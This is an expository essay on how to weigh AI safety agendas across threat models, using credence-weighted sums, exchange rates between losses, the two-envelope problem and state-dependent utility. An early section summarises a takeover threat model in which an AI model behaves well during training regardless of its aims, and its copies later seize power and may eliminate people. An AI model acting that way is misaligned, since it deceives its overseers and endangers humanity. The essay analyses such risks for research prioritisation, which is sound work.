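# Comparing the value of AI safety work across threat models

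## Threat models, safety agendas and the need for a common unit

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The worst outcomes its researchers discuss are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers disagree, often sharply, about how either would happen. A threat model is an account of how AI would lead to catastrophe, including the causes, the order of events and the outcome. An agenda is a line of research or policy work meant to reduce the danger. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders and researchers have to choose between agendas, usually without knowing which threat model is right.

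A natural way to compare safety agendas is to give each threat model a credence, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. The good each agenda would do if a threat model were true is then estimated and multiplied by the credence in that model. These results are added up for each agenda, and the one with the highest total is chosen. The addition is a problem because it requires the good an agenda does against one kind of catastrophe to be in the same unit as the good it does against a very different kind.

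### Fast takeover and gradual disempowerment

Many threat models have been published. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists several involving power-seeking systems, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably ends in loss of control, and Leonard Dung's four-premise argument for the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines "loss of control" more broadly. It includes AI systems actively undermining human control, as in fast takeover, and people passively giving control away, as in gradual disempowerment.

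In a fast takeover, misaligned AI systems (systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended) quickly seize control against human resistance. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes Cotra's argument for how this could happen. A company trains one powerful model, first on large amounts of data and then with human feedback on many kinds of task. The model becomes a capable planner and comes to understand its situation, including that people are training and grading it. From then on, good behaviour earns reward whatever the model's real aims are, so it is weak evidence about those aims. The company then sets many copies to work on science and technology. As human control weakens, the copies have a motive and an opportunity to take power and defend it, possibly by eliminating the people who might take it back.

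In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without the need for a plan or a seizure of power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the idea its best-known statement in 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites them for the claim that the danger may come from interactions between several social systems, each of which drifts away from human influence. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thinking and consent, so workers can withdraw their labour, consumers can spend elsewhere and voters can remove a government. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), summarising the argument in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, say that these checks may weaken as AI substitutes for each of the human inputs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic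 AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler chain in which AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, people can no longer earn enough for their basic needs, and they lose their autonomy.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI systems with aims of their own act against people | AI replaces human labour and judgement, and institutions stop depending on people |
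| Speed | Perhaps weeks or months for the decisive part | Years or decades |
| Warning | Possibly very little, since the systems have reason to behave well until they can win | Plenty of visible change, but perhaps no single event that reveals the danger |
| End state | AI systems hold power; people are dead or under their control | People may survive, well or badly off, without influence over what happens |

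How bad each of these end states is, and how much worse one is than the other, is a question of its own.

The two columns are less distinct than a table makes them look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates an acute catastrophe from a gradual loss of agency, but points out that each can contribute to the other. Institutions that depend heavily on AI are less well protected against a catastrophe, and the disruption that follows a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. Both could happen to some degree, so treating them as alternatives is a simplification, though a useful one for thinking about what to fund.

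### Why the threat model matters for the choice

If fast takeover is the correct threat model, the work that looks most useful is on the AI systems themselves: finding out what goals a system actually has, testing whether it behaves differently when it could get away with misbehaving, and limiting its permissions. This work could stop the catastrophe at its source, but it has to succeed before the systems are strong enough to resist.

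Much of that work would not address gradual disempowerment, because each system may be doing what its owner asks. The harm comes from what happens to everyone else once owners, firms and ministries no longer need them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore places much of the risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and in whether people's social and economic needs are met. A suitable agenda might be policy work that secures incomes and political influence for people whose labour the economy no longer needs.

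Some measures that appear to help in both cases may help less in one of them. For example, requiring a person to approve every important decision could hinder a system that is trying to act in secret. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that approval procedures offer little protection when reviewers lack the time, information, competence or real authority to refuse. In a gradual disempowerment, reviewers would be losing these things.

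There is also some tension between how probable a threat model is and how much guidance it gives. The *Threat Model Literature Review* judged each model by how useful it is for generating and prioritizing alignment research. It praised Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for splitting the argument into six claims with a probability for each, which together give about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 (Carlsmith would adjust that upward somewhat). But it also found that the report makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions. Part of the reason is that Carlsmith's account is broad enough to include many other threat models. Cotra's story assumes a particular way of training AI, which gives researchers more to work with but also means that more assumptions have to hold.

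### What researchers believe

Saeri and colleagues published the newest large survey of expert opinion in June 2026. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they were competent to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. The risk closest to fast takeover was AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. Experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe if governments and organizations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, 8 points lower than without them. The list also includes loss of human agency and autonomy, the risk closest to gradual disempowerment. Even with the measures in place, experts gave every risk at least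 a 5% chance of catastrophe.

These numbers cannot serve as credences across threat models. The study counts an outcome as "catastrophic" if it causes at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, which is much less severe than the end states in the table above. The experts also rated each risk separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining them into one figure because the categories overlap.

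The most recent survey to split credence between scenarios is from 2021. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was sent to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". One scenario, named after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is close to fast takeover. Two more come from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In the scenario from the first part of the essay, many AI systems pursue crude measurable targets while human goals slowly lose their influence over the future. This is the closest of the five to gradual disempowerment. The scenario from the second part involves influence-seeking AI systems. The last two scenarios are war and misuse.

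The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other", but hardly any respondents seem to have thought the scenarios were about equally likely. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The similar medians therefore come from combining answers that differed widely. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

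The survey's age is a further reason for caution, since it predates both ChatGPT and the paper that made gradual disempowerment a familiar term. Later evidence is only qualitative. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the most common story of existential disaster was still takeover by unaligned AI, though some respondents stressed extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions.

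Respondents to the 2021 survey estimated each scenario's share of the catastrophes, which differs from the credence that a threat model is correct. If two models have the same credence but catastrophe is twice as likely under the first, the first gets twice the share. Anyone using the survey to choose agendas first has to correct for how likely catastrophe is under each model.

### The credence-weighted sum

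Credence-weighted choice means choosing the agenda whose benefit, averaged over threat models by credence, is highest. Write p(m) for the credence in threat model m, and b(a, m) for the benefit of agenda a if m is the true model. The score of agenda a is then

V(a) = Σ p(m) × b(a, m)

where the sum runs over all the threat models and the credences add up to 1. This is the ordinary expected-value rule of decision theory, with threat models in the place of states of the world. The requirement that credences add up to 1 already asks for something, since the threat models must not overlap and must leave nothing out. The 20% for "other" in the 2021 survey is awkward for that reason. Nobody can say what an agenda achieves in a scenario that nobody has described.

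In practice, many people instead pick the most probable threat model and back whatever works best under it. Someone with a credence of 0.51 in fast takeover would then ignore the other 0.49, however much an agenda could achieve under the other threat models. One convenience of this approach is that it never requires comparing benefits across threat models.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates that comparison. Agenda A might be research on detecting and containing misaligned systems, and agenda B might be policy work to preserve people's economic and political influence. Each entry is the number of percentage points by which the agenda reduces the chance of catastrophe if the column's threat model is true.

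| | Fast takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agenda A | 4 points | 1 point |
| Agenda B | 1 point | 8 points |

Each agenda helps a little with threat models other than its own. Tools that show what an AI system is doing also help people who try to hold institutions to account, and a society that depends less on AI is harder to take over.

The percentage points in the two columns are points of different things. Four points in the first column are four points off the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe, and eight points in the second are eight points off the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe. To add them one needs to know how the losses compare. Let the loss from a fast takeover catastrophe count as 1, and let d, the exchange rate, be the loss from a gradual disempowerment catastrophe divided by the loss from a fast takeover catastrophe.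 Then

A scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 × d = 2 + 0.5d

B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 × d = 0.5 + 4d

B is worth more than A when 3.5d is greater than 1.5, so d must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, d is 1, and B is worth 4.5 to A's 2.5. If gradual disempowerment is only a fifth as bad as the other catastrophe, d is 0.2, and A is worth 2.1 to B's 1.3. The credences and percentage points are the same in both cases, and d can't be derived from either. Adding the points without weighting them assumes, without argument, that d is 1.

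The higher a person's credence in fast takeover, the higher the exchange rate d must be for them to choose B. With a credence of p in fast takeover and 1 − p in gradual disempowerment, the break-even value of d is 3p / (7(1 − p)). At p = 0.7 it is exactly 1, so a person with that credence should choose B only if gradual disempowerment is the worse catastrophe. The 2021 respondents disagreed so widely that some would choose differently even if they all agreed on d.

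The same gap appears in real data. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic measures reduced the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points and the chance from AI-driven centralization of power by 7, from 18% to 11%. Which gain is larger depends on whether the two catastrophes are equally severe, and the researchers doubt that their scale ensures this. They mention that authoritarian lock-in, which shares the top level with "more than 1 million deaths", might belong closer to 100 million. If lives were the unit, two entries at the same level would then differ by a factor of a hundred.

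### What the sum requires of its unit

Scales of measurement differ in which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. If we have only the places in a race, we know that first finished ahead of second, but not by how much. On an interval scale, the distances are meaningful too, but the zero point is a convention. In Celsius, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

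An ordinal scale is too weak for credence-weighting. If A beats B under fast takeover and B beats A under gradual disempowerment, choosing between them requires knowing by how much. The severity levels in the 2025 expert survey have this weakness. They run from 1 to 5, but in terms of deaths, level 3 covers 1 to 99, level 4 goes up to a million and level 5 has no upper limit. Averaging these levels, as the survey does to get a severity of 3.49 for several risks, treats the steps between them as equal.

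The sum does not require a ratio scale for the value of whole outcomes, because adding the same amount to every outcome under one model leaves the ranking of the agendas unchanged. Suppose someone decides that the world is better in every respect if gradual disempowerment is the true model, perhaps because a rich and peaceful economy comes with it, and adds 1,000 units to the value of every outcome under that model. With a credence of 0.5, the totals for A and B both rise by 500. The ranking is unaffected only if the choice of agenda does not change the credences. If agenda B also made fast takeover more likely to be the true model, the absolute levels would matter. Multiplying all the values under one model by 10, by contrast, multiplies d by 10 and can reverse the choice.

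The formula therefore requires an interval scale within each threat model and a common unit of difference between them. For example, if one thermometer shows a rise of 4 degrees Celsius and another shows a rise of 8 degrees Fahrenheit, we can add or compare the two rises only if we know that a Celsius degree is 1.8 times the size of a Fahrenheit degree. The second rise is then about 4.4 degrees Celsius. Water freezes at 0 on one scale and 32 on the other, but this difference doesn't affect the conversion.

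Benefits and losses are differences, so they have a true zero, which is no change. The ratio of two losses, d, can therefore be meaningful even if no one can say how good either world is as a whole. Comparing two threat models requires one such exchange rate, and each further threat model requires another, so the six options in the 2021 survey would require five.

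## Why the answer can depend on the unit chosen

Comparing two agendas within one threat model doesn't require the exchange rate d, which is hard to estimate. In the two-agenda example, A does four times as much good as B if fast takeover is the true model (4 points against 1), and an eighth as much if gradual disempowerment is (1 against 8). Both ratios hold whatever d is, so averaging them by credence seems to be a way to compare the agendas without estimating d.

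With a credence of 0.5 in each model, the average value of A in units of B is

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 2.06

so A looks about twice as good as B. But one can just as well turn the ratios over. In units of A, agenda B is worth 1/4 under fast takeover and 8 under gradual disempowerment, and its average is

0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.125

so B looks about four times as good as A. The credences and the percentage points are the same in both calculations, yet a different agenda comes out ahead each time.

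### The two-envelopes problem

The two-envelope problem in decision theory has the same structure. Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice that sum in another, shuffles them and lets a player take one. If the player's envelope holds x, the other holds either 2x or x/2 with equal probability, so its expected value seems to be 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x/2 = 1.25x. The player should apparently swap, but after the swap the same argument favors swapping back.

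Suppose the envelopes hold $50 and $100. If the other envelope holds twice as much as the player's, x is $50. If it holds half as much, x is $100. The mistake in the 1.25x figure is adding units of $50 to units of $100 as though they were the same. In dollars, swapping either gains or loses $50, and each envelope is worth $75 on average.

Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, proves that ratios are nevertheless safe to average if the unit has the same expected size in every case the average covers. The amount in the player's own envelope fails this condition, but the total in the two envelopes meets it, since the total is $150 whichever envelope the player holds. Each envelope contains either a third or two thirds of the total, which averages to a half, so there is no reason to swap.

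Agenda B generally fails it too. It takes 1 point off the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe or 8 points off the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe, and these are equally valuable only if d is 1/8. Agenda A does equal good under both models only if d is 4. So in both calculations at the start of this section, choosing the unit also meant choosing an exchange rate.

| Unit | Value of d at which the unit is valid | Average for A | Average for B |
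|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda B | 1/8 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Agenda A | 4 | 1 | 4.125 |
| A and B together | 5/9 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The last row copies the solution that worked for the envelopes. It also depends on a particular exchange rate, though it looks fairer than the other two rows. Together the agendas take off 5 points under fast takeover and 9 under gradual disempowerment, and these are worth the same only if d is 5/9. The envelopes contain the same total either way, whereas the combined good of two agendas can easily differ between threat models. B wins in the last row because 5/9 is above the break-even value of 3/7.

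The envelope puzzle has a clean solution because dollars have a value outside the game. Whether the agendas can be compared as cleanly depends on whether anything outside them can serve as the unit.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Brian Tomasik found the same reversal in ethics. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he imagines that two elephants and one human are about to suffer temporary pain, and we can spare either the human or both elephants. He assumes an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an outdated figure that he keeps for the example. He gives a probability of 0.5 to the view that pain matters in proportion to brain size and 0.5 to the view that every individual counts equally.

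If helping the human is the unit, helping the two elephants is worth 2 on the equal view and 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 on the brain-size view, which averages to 1.25. If helping the elephants is the unit, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the equal view and 2 on the brain-size view, which also averages to 1.25. Each option therefore has the higher average value when the other is the unit.

Tomasik's diagnosis depends on what the uncertainty is about. Suppose a single value function measures pleasure by the firing of neurons in certain brain regions, and we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. We have studied human brains and know that the human's pleasure is 1. We have studied elephants less, and think the pleasure of the two together is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The elephants are then worth 1.25 on average and the human 1, so we should create the elephants. The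 answer is the same if we start out planning to create the elephants, because we would expect to lose 0.25 by switching to the human. Multiplying the value function by 1,000 doesn't change the answer either, because it scales the human's value and both possible values for the elephants equally.

Now suppose that we know all the facts about brains but are unsure which of two value functions to accept. The first, f1, gives the human 1 and the two elephants 1/2. The second, f2, gives the human 1 and the elephants 2. The averages are again 1 and 1.25. But a person who was certain of f1 would make the same choices with 1,000 × f1, so there is no reason to prefer one version to the other. If we use 1,000 × f1, the human is worth 500.5 on average and the elephants 251, so the human is now worth more. We can get either answer by scaling up one of the functions far enough. Tomasik concludes that the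 puzzle has no solution in this case. Philosophers have proposed anchors for comparing different value functions, but each anchor needs its own justification.

In 2018 Holden Karnofsky described the same difficulty at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was unsure whether a chicken's interests count for at least 1% as much as a human's or for nothing. If the unit is an improved human life, a credence above 10% in the first view gives a chicken an expected weight of more than 0.1% of a human's. Because a dollar can help so many chickens, that is probably enough to justify spending a great deal on them. If the unit is an improved chicken life, a human life is worth either at most 100 units or an astronomical number, and even a modest credence in the astronomical number favors spending on humans. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

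### Whether threat models share a value function

Threat models look more like the case with one value function. They differ on what AI systems will do and how institutions will respond, which are questions of fact, even if we learn the answers too late to use them. The argument for a common scale has four steps.

1. Threat models are rival accounts of what will happen.
2. A value function can rate every outcome, whatever caused it.
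3. A person with one such function can therefore compare the loss from a fast takeover catastrophe with the loss from a gradual disempowerment catastrophe.
4. So a common scale exists for anyone who has such a function, and d is a ratio between two differences on it.

The third and fourth steps follow from the first two if the function gives the sizes of differences as well as an order. Most of the doubt is about the first two steps, and about whether real people have such a function.

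The first step is true of threat models as defined here, but people's actual views often mix facts with values. Open Philanthropy, for example, weighed "worldviews", by which it means sets of debatable beliefs that mix facts, moral values and ideas about method. A belief in gradual disempowerment can be a similar mixture. Two people may both expect a rich and peaceful world in which AI systems run everything, but only one of them may call it a catastrophe. If that person reports a high credence in "catastrophe by gradual disempowerment" and the other reports a low one, they appear to disagree about what will happen when they disagree only about its value. The remedy is to describe what happens in terms that both accept and let each person's value function determine how good or bad it is.

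Differences in method are harder to separate out. Some people distrust numerical estimates of unprecedented events, so they may discount fast takeover. Karnofsky points out, in a discussion of animals, that assigning a probability to this kind of distrust and including it in the calculation already assumes that such calculations are trustworthy.

One could object to the second step because causes can matter in themselves. Losing control of the future to systems that seized it might be worse than giving it away through a long series of free choices, even if the final state is the same. Someone who believes this can include the history in the description of the outcome, so that "lost by force" and "given away" are separate outcomes with separate ratings. The second step then still holds, but the value function has to rate many more outcomes, most of which nobody has had to think about.

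Michael St. Jules argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024) that much of what looks like moral uncertainty about animals is factual uncertainty. We know from our own case how bad pain is, and learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make a headache matter less. But we don't know how far other animals have anything like it. He compares learning this to someone who values water finding out that ice is water. They would learn that there was more water in the world, without changing their values.

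Much of the uncertainty about d seems to be of this kind. We don't know whether people without influence would be healthy, free to move around and safe from abuse, but we already have some idea of what those things are worth. But St. Jules finds his own argument less convincing when the choice is between total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and person-affecting views, on which what matters is how things go for particular people and creating additional happy people is not in itself an improvement. He suspects that the two may rest on different foundations of value. This matters for d because human extinction would prevent all future generations, while gradual disempowerment might not. Someone who has settled on one of these views has a common scale, but the four-step argument does not provide one for someone torn between them.

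### When the exchange rate itself is uncertain

Even with one value function, knowing the possible ratios between two losses is not enough to rank the agendas. Suppose someone thinks d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5. Its average is 2.6, which gives scores of 3.3 for A and 10.9 for B. But the person could just as well set the loss from gradual disempowerment to 1. The loss from fast takeover is then either 5 or 0.2, which also averages to 2.6, and the scores become 5.7 for A and 5.3 for B. The choice of unit again changes which agenda scores higher, but this time the unit is the loss from one of the two catastrophes rather than the value of one of the two agendas.

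Derek Shiller's *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* (2024), a reply to Tomasik, explains that a new ratio between two values could mean that one is higher than we thought or that the other is lower, and that we can't tell which from the ratio alone. The person with the uncertain d therefore also needs to know which loss is uncertain. Measured in some outside unit, the loss from fast takeover might be known to be 10 while the loss from gradual disempowerment is 2 or 50. Or the loss from gradual disempowerment might be known to be 10 while the loss from fast takeover is 50 or 2. In both cases d is 0.2 or 5, but the first case favours B and the second favours A.

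Shiller would hold fixed whatever we know independently of the theories in question. He was defending a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities that compares the welfare of different species. The project assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, sets human capacity for welfare at 1, and treats the capacities of other species as unknown multiples of it. Humans can serve as the fixed point because we know what human pain feels like, whichever theory of animal minds is true.

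Readers objected that an intelligent alien could reason the same way. One supposes that moral worth depends only on neuron count, and that a human has N neurons. The human gives the alien a 50% chance of having N as well, a 25% chance of N/10 and a 25% chance of 10N. The alien's expected number of neurons is then 3.025N, so by this reasoning the human should save the alien. The alien, with the same kind of uncertainty about humans, should save the human. This reader thinks the symmetry shows that the reasoning is wrong. Shiller replies that the two need not agree because they have different evidence, since each knows its own experience and not the other's.

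Another commenter agreed that the problem disappears if one starts with probabilities for both quantities and updates them on the evidence, but had never seen anyone do it. For the two catastrophes, this would mean estimating a range for each loss in some outside unit, then deriving d from the two estimates. If fast takeover is bad mainly because of the future it would prevent, the size of that loss is far from known. Fast takeover is then a less natural fixed point than it may seem, even though extinction is easy to describe.

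### How settled people's values are

The four-step argument applies to anyone who has a value function, but it is doubtful that many people have one that covers these outcomes. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. If so, people may form an answer for d only when asked, and a different wording might have led them to a different answer.

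Studies of how people think about extinction support this worry. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about the difference between extinction and a catastrophe that humanity barely survives. Most thought that extinction should be prevented, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More did when the question was about an animal species or prompted them to think about long-term consequences. These judgements concern the sizes of differences in value, which d requires, and they changed with the question. The change doesn't necessarily mean that people have no values on the subject, since some may have overlooked the long term until the question mentioned it. If so, their later answers are better evidence of what they care about.

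*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports more recent results from the United States and China. Most respondents considered preventing extinction a priority for society, alongside others such as healthcare and education, but not the highest one. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become the highest priority, they gave median answers of 30% and 40% in two of the studies and 20% and 22% in the control groups of two others. Respondents evidently weigh extinction against other goods, although the threshold varies by a factor of two. None of the questions covered a world in which people survive without influence, so the results give no estimate of d.

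A rough value function may be enough for many decisions. In the two-agenda example, someone who thinks d is between 0.5 and 2 should choose B, because that whole range lies above 3/7. Someone whose range is 0.2 to 0.8 can't tell which agenda to choose, because 3/7 falls inside it. How much vague values matter therefore depends on the agendas as well as on the person.

### What choices reveal about credences

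If people find it hard to state their values, we could try to infer them from what they do. Economists and statistical decision theorists have long inferred beliefs from bets. They assume that someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry thinks rain is more likely. But this inference works only if $100 is worth as much to the person in the rain as in dry weather. When the worth of a payoff depends on which state of the world occurs, decision theorists call the person's utility state-dependent.

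*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, uses an example to show how serious the problem is. There are three possible states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. Someone is indifferent between three tickets, each paying one dollar in a different state. If a dollar is equally valuable in every state, the person's credence in each state must be 1/3.

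The same person is also indifferent between a ticket for 100 yen in the first state, one for 125 yen in the second and one for 150 yen in the third, because each sum is worth a dollar in the state where it is paid. If we assume instead that a yen is equally valuable in every state, then 100 times the first credence must equal 125 times the second and 150 times the third. This gives credences of 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. A dollar and a yen cannot both have a constant value, because the exchange rate differs between states. But the person's choices are the same under either assumption, so an observer cannot tell from them which currency does.

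The general result takes one line to prove. In the credence-weighted sum, each threat model contributes

credence × loss from the catastrophe × percentage points removed

Doubling a threat model's credence and halving its loss leaves their product unchanged. Any set of credences that gives every model some probability can be paired with losses that leave every agenda's score unchanged. Baccelli (2019) says in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that we can infer credences and utilities from choices only as a pair, and that we can't tell from behaviour which pair is correct. The usual axioms of rational choice do not help, because the original and rescaled pairs both satisfy them.

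In the two-agenda example, someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each model and thinks gradual disempowerment is half as bad as fast takeover (d = 0.5) would score A at 2.25 and B at 2.5. Someone who has credences of 2/3 in fast takeover and 1/3 in gradual disempowerment, and thinks the two catastrophes are equally bad, would score A at 3 and B at 3.33. Each score is 4/3 of the first person's, so the two people would rank these agendas the same way, along with any others whose effects they estimated alike. Many other pairs of beliefs and values lead to the same choices.

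| Credence in fast takeover | Credence in gradual disempowerment | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1/5 | 2 |

The people in the top and bottom rows disagree strongly about what will happen and how bad it would be, but a funder's records would look the same for both.

An observer therefore cannot infer from a foundation's grants that its staff expect a fast takeover. Suppose the staff choose A over B. An observer who assumes that both catastrophes are equally bad will infer that the staff's credence in fast takeover is above 0.7. But staff with a credence of only 0.3 would make the same choice if they thought gradual disempowerment was less than about 18% as bad as fast takeover. The observer is also assuming, without evidence from the grants, that the staff accept the table's figures for what each agenda would achieve.

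*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a similar case, in which a local expert believes that a candidate will win an election but dreads it so much that no prize would be worth anything to her if he did. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who takes her bets as a forecast will be badly misled. Likewise, a safety researcher's choice to work only on fast takeover could reflect a forecast, a judgement about what is worth saving, or both.

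An observer can sometimes tell from a person's choices that the credences inferred from them are wrong. Baccelli also discusses Mr. Smith, a character from the correspondence of the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks success and failure equally likely, and that her death would make him cautious about money, changing the value of a sum to him from its face value to its square root. Offered $100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on the failure of the operation (0.5 × 10 = 5). Offered $9, he would rather bet on the failure (0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against 0.9). Because his preference reverses with the size of the prize, an observer can tell that something is wrong with the inference. But if her death would simply halve the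 value of every sum, his bets would be consistent, and the observer would infer a credence of 1/3 in failure when the true figure is 1/2. The exchange rate d is also a constant multiplier, so an observer can't detect it from choices.

Elias Tsakas argues in *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) that assuming a state-independent value for payoffs is reasonable only when we are confident that the person has no stake in which state is actual. People who fund work on human extinction have a very large stake in whether it happens.

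### Asking about credences and stakes separately

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's remedy is to ask about hypothetical options in which a chance device with known probabilities determines both the state of the world and the prize. The answer then depends only on the person's values, not on their credences. For example, a person could be told that a fair coin decides which threat model is true, with heads for fast takeover and tails for gradual disempowerment. They would then choose between taking 1 point off the chance of catastrophe if the coin lands heads and taking 2 points off if it lands tails. Someone who is indifferent has a d of 0.5.

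Once d is known, we can infer a person's credences from their choices between real projects. Suppose the same person is also indifferent between taking 1 point off the chance of a fast takeover catastrophe and 2 points off the chance of a gradual disempowerment catastrophe. Since 2 × 0.5 = 1, the stakes on the two sides are equal, so the credences must be equal too. If the person instead required 4 points off the chance of gradual disempowerment, their credence in fast takeover would be twice as high as their credence in gradual disempowerment, or 2/3.

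The drawback of this method is that it relies on answers to questions about choices no one will ever face. Baccelli argues in the 2015 paper that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some way like this. Many economists have resisted this because people can say anything about an imaginary coin. The other option in the literature is to look at cases where people can influence which state comes about. Some AI policies might give people that influence, for example by making a sudden takeover less feasible while the economy continues to automate. A person's willingness to pay for that change would show which world they prefer, but it would depend on everything else that differs between the two worlds, as well as on the two losses.

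Researchers can also ask people directly for their credences, as in the surveys of AI researchers, and ask them the coin question as well. The two answers imply a set of funding choices, which can be compared with the choices each person actually makes. If someone reports credences of 0.5 and a d of 1 but keeps choosing A over B, they either need to revise an answer or have a different view of what the two agendas would achieve.

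## Probability of existential catastrophe as the common unit

People who compare safety agendas usually measure each one by how many percentage points, or fractions of a point, it takes off the probability of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this unit in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". *Existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes his estimate that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years.

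If both catastrophes in the two-agenda example are existential, lowering the probability of either by one percentage point lowers the total probability of existential catastrophe by the same amount, so the points can be added and B is the better choice. In effect, using this unit sets d to 1. One argument for that value is that if both events destroy nearly all of the future's potential value, neither can be much worse than the other.

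### How the definition limits the exchange rate

Bostrom (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, concludes that "potential" has to mean something like expected value. If it meant the value of the best future that is still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would have destroyed no potential. On her account, an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, measured as the difference in value between that future and immediate, painless extinction.

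The required fraction is vague. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Either threshold limits d if nothing is worse than extinction and a future without catastrophe is worth the same under both threat models. With the 90% threshold, every existential catastrophe destroys between 90% and 100% of the value, so d lies between 0.9 and 1.11. With the 50% threshold, d lies between 0.5 and 2. Both ranges are above the break-even value of 3/7, so B is better under either threshold.

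This works only if gradual disempowerment passes the threshold. Suppose it would destroy 48% of the value and a fast takeover would destroy all of it. With a 50% threshold, gradual disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe, so preventing it adds nothing to the score. A then scores 2 and B scores 0.5, although with the true d of 0.48, A scores 2.24 and B scores 2.42.

Slow processes cause a further difficulty, since both definitions were written with events in mind. If people's loss of influence removed 3% of the remaining expected value each year for 30 years, no single year's loss would come near either threshold, but the total loss would be about 60%. One of the definitions that Greaves considers compares the expected value of the future at two dates. Under that definition, this process would count as an existential catastrophe if the dates were far enough apart and the threshold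 was 50%, but not if it was 90%.

Greaves also notes that using extinction as the benchmark assumes that extinction is enormously bad. Some person-affecting views may not support that, and people who hold them would need a different benchmark.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom turned the unit into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which someone trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published William MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against the rule and identifies the assumption that would justify it.

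The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under it, the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and nothing we do can move the outcome outside them. Value here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only if we can also change the probability of the low cluster, and if differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

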